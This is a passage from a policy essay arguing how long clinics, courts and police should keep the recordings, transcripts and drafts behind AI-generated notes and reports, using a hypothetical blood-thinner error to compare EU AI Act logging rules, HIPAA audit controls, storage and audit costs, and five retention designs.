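But the software could also link line 9 to the patient's remark at 06:10, because both mention the drug. A program that looks for similar wording may treat "I stopped the blood thinner" as support for "Continues blood thinner". A doctor who saw the link but did not read the passage would be more confident in a false statement than if there had been no link.

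Links from the note to the transcript also can't reveal omissions, because a missing sentence has no link. To show omissions, the software would have to highlight the parts of the conversation that no sentence in the note cites. Much of a visit is small talk, so the doctor would have to read a lot of highlighted text to find an important symptom. Neither method works once the clinic deletes the transcript.

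Courts could use links to the original recording. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives the example of a tool that searches a hearing transcript for a topic so that the user can find the right place in the audio. This design seems better for evidence than a summary because it lets the judge check the recording.

### Signed provenance labels

A provenance label is attached to a file and records where it came from. The best-known system is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The camera or program that makes the file adds a list of its origin and edits, ties the list to the file with a hash, and signs it with a digital certificate. Anyone can check that the hash matches and that the certificate is genuine.

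Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva (2026), in *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI*, tested such labels on AI-generated images, audio and video. The check recognised 99.8% of untouched files, but none after ordinary handling, such as cropping or re-encoding for a social media site. Watermarks, which are hidden signals in the content itself, lasted better. The best of the three tested survived in 86% of cases after ordinary handling, but in only 24% after someone tried to remove it.

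Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva did not test text, but text is probably even easier to separate from its label. The clinicians in the English Midlands who copied notes from a phone app into the patient's record would have left any label behind. A missing label therefore proves very little, because innocent handling removes it just as tampering does. A valid label is stronger evidence, unless someone has stolen the signing key. The two researchers left stolen keys out of their measurements because cryptography alone cannot defend against key theft.

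In the example, a label would be most useful on the audio file. If the phone signed the file before any noise reduction, the label would show when the phone made the recording and that nobody had edited it since. On the signed note, a label could prove only that the vendor's software wrote the draft and that the doctor signed the final version, which nobody disputes.

The EU already requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output, including text, in a machine-readable form. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, gave systems on the market before August 2, 2026 until December 2 to comply. The Act exempts software that does not substantially alter its input or the input's meaning. A scribe vendor might claim this exemption because its notes keep the meaning of the conversation, but in a case like the blood thinner one, the two sides would be arguing about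 whether the note did so.

### The EU's logging rules

Article 12 of the AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* lists three purposes for these logs: identifying risks and substantial changes to the system, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping its users monitor how it operates. The purposes do not include proving what happened in one patient's visit. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, where the log must include the input that led to a match and identify the people who verified it. A scribe vendor could probably comply without logging drafts or transcripts.

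Organisations that use a high-risk system must keep its logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to *Record keeping*, a guide to the Act. Providers have a similar duty for logs they control. If a patient has two years to sue, logs kept for only six months could be deleted 18 months before the deadline.

The 2026 regulation postponed these duties because the technical standards were late. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as some court and police tools, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of the standards, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

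| Software | High-risk? | Logging duty starts |
|---|---|---|
| Speech-to-text for court hearings | No, in the Commission's view | None |
| Court software that also selects the key arguments for the judge | Possibly | December 2, 2027 |
| Ambient scribe that needs outside certification as a medical device | Probably | August 2, 2028 |
| Ambient scribe that needs no outside certification | Probably not | None |

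Vela and Pellicer write that the Act treats AI in judicial proceedings as high-risk, but the European Commission interprets it more narrowly in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026). The Commission says a court's transcription software does not help the judge to research or interpret the facts, even though the transcript may become evidence and its errors may affect people's rights. Its answer could change if AI also summarises the transcript or picks out arguments. This distinction is based on how much the software decides, but it doesn't account for errors such as a dropped "not", which can do as much damage in a transcript as in a summary. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

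Whether a scribe is high-risk depends on medical device law. An AI device is high-risk if an independent assessor has to approve it, which in practice means roughly Class IIa and above, according to a lawyer quoted in RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*. Tandem Health had placed its scribe in the lower Class I. Sweden's Medical Products Agency inspected it and concluded that it belonged in Class IIa at least, because clinicians base later care on its notes, the company reports in *MDR Class I is not enough for an AI medical scribe*. Tandem has since obtained Class IIa certification and says its AI scribe is the first in Europe to have it. If other regulators follow Sweden, most European scribes that write notes will face the logging duty.

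Even then, a scribe model already on the market in August 2028 is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. Vendors update their software often and will probably dispute whether a new language model counts as a significant change. The Commission can also limit providers' duties, including those in Article 12, where device law gives equal protection. It must specify those cases by August 2, 2027.

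The Act does not apply in Great Britain, where the medicines regulator, the MHRA, published its own guidance on classifying these products, *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, in July 2026.

### HIPAA's audit controls

In the United States, HIPAA's security rule requires clinics and the vendors that handle their patient data to have ways to "record and examine activity" in systems that contain electronic health information. The rule does not list what the logs must contain or how long to keep them. Some clinics keep them for six years because HIPAA requires compliance documents to be kept that long.

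These controls exist mainly to catch people who look at or change records without permission. If someone at the clinic quietly edited the note after the woman's stroke, the log should show the login and the time. But the controls would not help anyone trace line 9, which was false before any person opened the draft. A clinic can follow the rule without storing the draft, the model version or the copy of the medication list.

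## Should the law require originals to be kept?

Courts and police should have to keep the recordings behind their records for as long as anyone can rely on those records. A duty that strict would probably do more harm than good in clinics. A better rule would require clinics to keep the audio for about 90 days after sign-off, and the transcript and first draft for about three years. Canadian privacy regulators would think that too long, and some researchers would want the transcripts kept for longer.

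### What nobody can find once the source is gone

The main argument for requiring originals to be kept is that once they are gone, nobody can reliably find the errors a doctor missed. Gerke and Simon warn that false statements left in the chart as a result could harm patients over time.

The reasons for keeping originals do not settle whether clinics should keep recordings. Bender and Muldowney (2026), in *Why you should refuse to let your doctor record you*, argue that patients should refuse to be recorded, which would also prevent the software's errors. But doctors who write notes from memory leave things out too, and one patient's refusal does not protect patients who agree to be recorded.

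Deleting the original also removes the patient's own words. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* argues that vendors who delete verbatim records risk erasing patients' voices, though it accepts that clinics must weigh this against privacy law and the risks of data theft and lawsuits over mismatches between the record and the note. In the blood thinner example, deletion would remove the only sentence that contradicts the chart.

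Doctors' organisations reply, as they did in *Raphael v. Mantei*, that an AI scribe is just a modern version of dictation and handwritten jottings, which doctors never had to keep. Doctors could reasonably discard dictation because they had composed the words and could explain them after the tape was gone. But a doctor who signed a line that software wrote may not know where it came from.

Pathology and mammography are closer comparisons. US federal rules require laboratories to keep the slides behind a tissue diagnosis for at least ten years, and clinics to keep mammograms for at least five, so that another specialist can look again. But a recording of a consultation can include private details that a slide does not, such as problems in the patient's marriage, so the comparison is a better reply to the doctors' organisations than to the privacy regulators.

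Deletion also lets one side decide what the other can dispute, and it is permanent, according to Athelas' *Scribe retention policy*. A clinic that picks a short retention period is not aiming at any particular patient, but it has heard from insurers that recordings tend to hurt the clinic. A legal minimum would take this choice away from the clinic, and a clinic that broke the rule could no longer call the deletion routine.

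Audits of the software also need the source. Fox and colleagues, for example, found omissions using lists of facts drawn entirely from the transcripts, and three AI critics checked each list against its transcript before the team used it.

*PIPA and AI scribes*, from British Columbia's privacy regulator (OIPC BC), recommends that private clinics regularly audit their scribes' accuracy but forbids them to keep voice recordings after transcription without "a clear and reasonable purpose". A clinic could do both by naming the audit as its purpose. Provincial law already requires an organisation that uses personal information to make a decision about someone to keep it for at least a year, so that the person can ask to see it. If a doctor consults the transcript before changing a prescription, the clinic should probably keep that transcript for at least that long.

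### What a recording gives away

Most privacy regulators still prefer that the files be deleted. *What health organizations need to know about the new AI scribe guidelines* (2026), a comparison of three Canadian provinces by the law firm BLG, reports that the regulators in Ontario and Alberta want clinics to delete recordings and transcripts once a clinician has validated the summary. The Ontario Medical Association's *AI scribe guidance tips* likewise advises doctors to keep both for no longer than the minimum time they need. Doctors' groups and privacy regulators often disagree, and their reasons for favouring deletion differ.

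Regulators have good reason to be concerned about audio. OIPC BC notes that a person's accent, pitch and speech patterns can identify them, and that others can use the voice to infer age, ethnicity or emotional state. Removing the patient's name does not prevent this. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* also observes that doctors used to leave asides and off-the-record remarks out of the chart, but a recording captures them all.

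A transcript contains no audio, so it avoids the biometric problem, but it still includes the remark about a brother's drinking. Software could cut passages that aren't needed for the note, but if it misjudged what mattered when writing the note, it might make the same mistake with the transcript and remove the sentence about the blood thinner.

Patients may also withhold information. Pickover (2026), in *Patients voice concern over GP AI transcription tools*, reports a poll for Healthwatch England in which patients said they would rather their doctor did not use the tools at some visits. A longer retention period would be worse for someone like Gerke and Simon's hypothetical patient, who kept quiet about her drug use.

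It is unclear how many people think about retention at all. Mental health providers at Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, told The Markup (*Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits*, 2026) that the consent process does not cover how long or where recordings are stored. Patients who don't know how long recordings are kept can't be reacting to the actual period, though they may imagine something worse. Researchers could tell patients different retention periods and compare what they disclose, but no such trial seems to exist.

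Any duty to keep originals should come with a right for patients to refuse the AI scribe. Digital Rights Watch's *New report finds AI scribe industry operating with no meaningful oversight* (2026) describes a Melbourne psychiatrist who turned away new patients if they declined an AI scribe, and the group wants patients to be able to refuse without any effect on their care. If they could not refuse, a retention law would force some of them to have years of therapy sessions archived. A patient should also be able to ask for early deletion, at least when no dispute is under way, because the evidence she would give up is mostly useful to her.

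The risk of theft grows with the number of recordings in storage. A health system with 2.5 million recorded visits a year would hold about 96,000 recordings at any moment if it deleted them after 14 days, 616,000 after 90 days and 17.5 million after seven years. A thief could take about 180 times as many recordings from the seven-year archive as from the 14-day store.

Short retention does not prevent every breach, however. DWW's *An Otter Disaster* describes a doctor who left an Ontario hospital in 2023 but stayed on the invitation list for a recurring meeting. In 2024 he used the email address on that list to open an account with Otter.ai, a transcription company, and its tool recorded and transcribed a meeting about patients. A retention limit would not have stopped the recording, and the hospital needed better control over its invitations.

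The vendor Commure already stores audio, transcripts and notes for six years, according to its *Data retention policy*. If a clinician deletes a visit, Commure keeps the data for legal and audit purposes in encrypted storage that only authorised staff can open. It attributes this to data retention regulations, yet UCLA Health deletes similar files after 14 days. A statute would at least clarify the legal requirements for both.

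### What would it cost?

Storage is cheap. IPCSG mentions a health system that used AI scribes for more than 2.5 million visits in a year. If each visit lasted 12 minutes and the software recorded at 64 kilobits per second:

One visit = 12 × 60 × 64,000 / 8 = 5.76 million bytes, or about 5.8 megabytes

One year = 5.76 megabytes × 2,500,000 = 14.4 terabytes

At an assumed cloud price of 2 cents per gigabyte a month, storing one year's audio would cost the system about $3,500 a year. Seven years of recordings would take up 101 terabytes and cost about $24,000 a year. Keeping one visit's recording for seven years would cost roughly one cent. A year's transcripts would take up only about 27 gigabytes.

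People's time costs more, but there are few figures for it. Misrai and colleagues favour keeping transcripts for audit but say the cost of independent audits at scale is uncertain. The table gives a rough estimate for the same health system, assuming staff time costs $60 an hour.

| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Seven years of audio | $24,000 |
| Audit | 1,000 visits, 20 minutes each | $20,000 |
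| Disclosure | One request per 1,000 visits, one hour each | $150,000 |
| Total | | $194,000, or about 8 cents per visit |

The request rate is a guess, and it matters more than anything else in the table. If requests were ten times as common, the total would be about $1.5 million, or 62 cents per visit. The estimate assumes staff need an hour per request to find the file, listen to it, and check for relatives who never agreed to its release. When OpenAI sought the New York Times's AI logs, the newspaper estimated that each text entry would take about a minute to review, but a 12-minute recording takes longer.

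The table leaves out security, lawyers' fees and the work of classifying the files. OIPC BC expects encryption, multifactor logins, incident response and staff training, but a clinic with electronic charts should already have most of these. The larger security cost is the extra harm from a breach, which is hard to estimate in dollars. On classification, Epstein Becker Green's *Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah Quoted in Healthcare IT News* notes that health systems must decide which transcripts, prompts and confidence scores belong in the legal medical record. A clear statute would spare them some of that work.

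If 3.5% of signed notes contain a potentially serious error, a random sample of 1,000 visits would give a 95% confidence interval of about 2.4% to 4.6%. A small practice with 5,000 visits a year would need nearly as large a sample for the same precision, and it couldn't spare 333 hours to check it. Vendors or regulators would have to pool visits from many small practices.

### Five designs and the blood thinner case

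Suppose the doctor signs the note on the day of the visit, the woman has her stroke on day 30, and she has two years to sue. Her lawyer may write to the clinic on day 60 or, if the woman is slow to suspect that the note is wrong, in month 23.

| What the clinic must keep | If her lawyer writes on day 60 | If her lawyer writes in month 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, for the life of the record | Audio, transcript and draft | Audio, transcript and draft |
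| Everything, for the limitation period | Audio, transcript and draft | Audio, transcript and draft, with a month to spare |
| Everything, until 90 days after sign-off | Audio, transcript and draft | Only the signed note |
| Transcript and draft, but no audio | Transcript and draft | Transcript and draft |
| A random sample of 1,000 visits a year | Almost certainly only the signed note | Almost certainly only the signed note |

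Keeping everything for the life of the record would give the patient the best evidence no matter when she sued. The jury could hear her say that she had stopped the drug, and the draft would show that the software, not the doctor, wrote the false line. But if one visit in 10,000 led to a dispute, the clinic would be keeping 9,999 private conversations for every one needed as evidence.

The limitation period, the time a person has to sue, is an awkward guide to how long recordings should be kept. In many US states the period can start when the patient discovers the harm, and children often get longer. Even with a fixed two-year limit, a patient could file on the last day and deliver the papers weeks later, after the clinic had deleted the recording. A flat three-year retention period would be easier to administer and would cover most cases.

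A fixed retention window after sign-off is the cheapest way to keep the audio while it is most useful. Under NHS England's suggested script, the audio is deleted once the clinician has checked the note, even though that clinician may have missed the error. A 30-day window would have closed on the day of the woman's stroke. A 90-day window would have covered the lawyer's first letter, and it is already a normal setting. Insight Health's *Data retention in Aura AI Scribe* lists 30, 60 and 90 days as options for administrators and says the longer window does not reduce performance.

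The window works much better if the patient reads the note before it closes. Norris, Salmi and colleagues (2026), in *What Patients Want from an Ambient Scribe*, had a panel of 14 patients and two clinicians watch role-played visits and read the AI-written notes. The panel found factual errors and omissions, including a note that listed anxiety as a diagnosis when the patient was reacting to the situation. If the woman had received her note that evening, with a plain list of current medicines, she might have spotted the blood thinner. But a sick patient may read less carefully than a panel, and a window this short would not help with a missed cancer that appears two years later.

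Keeping the transcript and draft preserves evidence of those slower harms without storing anyone's voice. In the woman's case, they would be nearly as good as the audio. The clinic could claim that the speech software misheard her, but an ordinary transcription error would not turn "I'm still taking it" into "I stopped the blood thinner two weeks ago". That claim would be much stronger if the dispute were about a dropped "not", and nobody could settle that dispute without the recording.

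A random sample would be very unlikely to help her, because the chance that it included her visit is one in 2,500. It would be useful for finding patterns. If the software copied outdated medicines into 1% of notes, a sample of 1,000 would contain about ten such notes. If it did so in 0.1%, the sample would have a 37% chance of containing none (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Misrai and colleagues suggest taking more of the sample from high-risk visits and adding a review whenever certain serious events occur. They designed this for auditing doctors' decisions, but it would suit audits of the software too.

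The best rule for clinics would combine parts of these designs. It would require them to keep the audio for 90 days, the transcript and draft for three years, and a small audited sample. A serious event should also suspend deletion. If an emergency admission did so, the woman's stroke on day 30 would have saved the audio before anyone thought of suing, provided the clinic heard about it. The law would have to bind vendors as well as clinics, because many institutions never receive the audio, according to IPCSG.

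### Legal shields and patients' own copies

Goodman and Morgan's proposed safe harbours would make hospitals more willing to keep transcripts, but the woman could not use her transcript. Clinics would not need that incentive if the law required them to keep the files.

The case for shielding what reviewers write is stronger. An auditor should be able to record that a doctor skims his drafts without the note being used in a lawsuit, or people will stop writing such things down. Misrai and colleagues want hospitals to keep audit findings separate from discipline and to let doctors contest them. Hospital policy can't bind a court, so a statute would have to protect the findings while leaving the recording available to the patient it concerns.

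Giving patients a copy of the recording would end the clinic's control over the evidence without requiring the clinic to keep a long archive. Copies also have uses beyond lawsuits. In AHCJ's *Dear doctor*, Paul Barr, who studies recordings of clinic visits, says they can especially help people with chronic conditions or memory problems. Giving patients copies might also suit Ontario and Alberta, where regulators want clinics to keep as little as possible.

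However, patients would take on the security risk. HIPAA does not cover recordings that patients make themselves, and it generally stops protecting a clinic's copy once the patient puts it in an ordinary phone app. Andrea Downing, founder of a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger health data protections, says in a story reprinted in Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026) that some of the best tools can have "the worst fine print". A controlling partner could also find the file on a shared phone, so patients should be free to decline a copy.

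The clinic would worry that a patient might edit her copy. It could detect this by keeping a hash of each recording. At 32 bytes each, the hashes for all 2.5 million visits would take 80 megabytes. But a hash wouldn't help if she deleted a recording that hurt her case, and after the 90-day window the clinic would have only the transcript.

### Do courts and police need a different answer?

Most objections to a duty to keep originals are weaker in a courtroom. Testimony is usually public, and witnesses know someone is making a record. Storage is trivial, since five hours of audio at the same quality takes up 144 megabytes.

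Courts should base how long they keep recordings on the consequences of the case. US federal clerks must keep the recording or notes for ten years, but a prisoner can serve longer than that, and someone can lose a job over a misdemeanour conviction long after a California court has destroyed the audio. A court should keep the recording for at least as long as the person is serving the sentence or can still challenge the conviction. The rule should also be stricter for clinical trials, where regulators already expect sites to preserve source records, than for ordinary care.

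Police recordings raise harder privacy questions, because body cameras film inside homes and record victims soon after an attack. But the footage is also worth keeping, because the person in the report had no chance to refuse being recorded and may be accused by the same police department that holds it. California requires police to keep the AI's first draft for as long as the report, but does not require the same for the footage. The draft can show what the officer changed, but checking whether those changes were right requires the footage.

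Legislatures could require that when an AI-drafted report leads to a charge or a complaint, police keep the footage behind it for as long as they keep the report. Departments may object that video is expensive to store. At an assumed 4 megabits per second, an hour of video takes up 1.8 gigabytes, compared with about 29 megabytes for the audio. Draft One works only from the audio, so even a department that could not afford to keep all its video could keep everything the software used.
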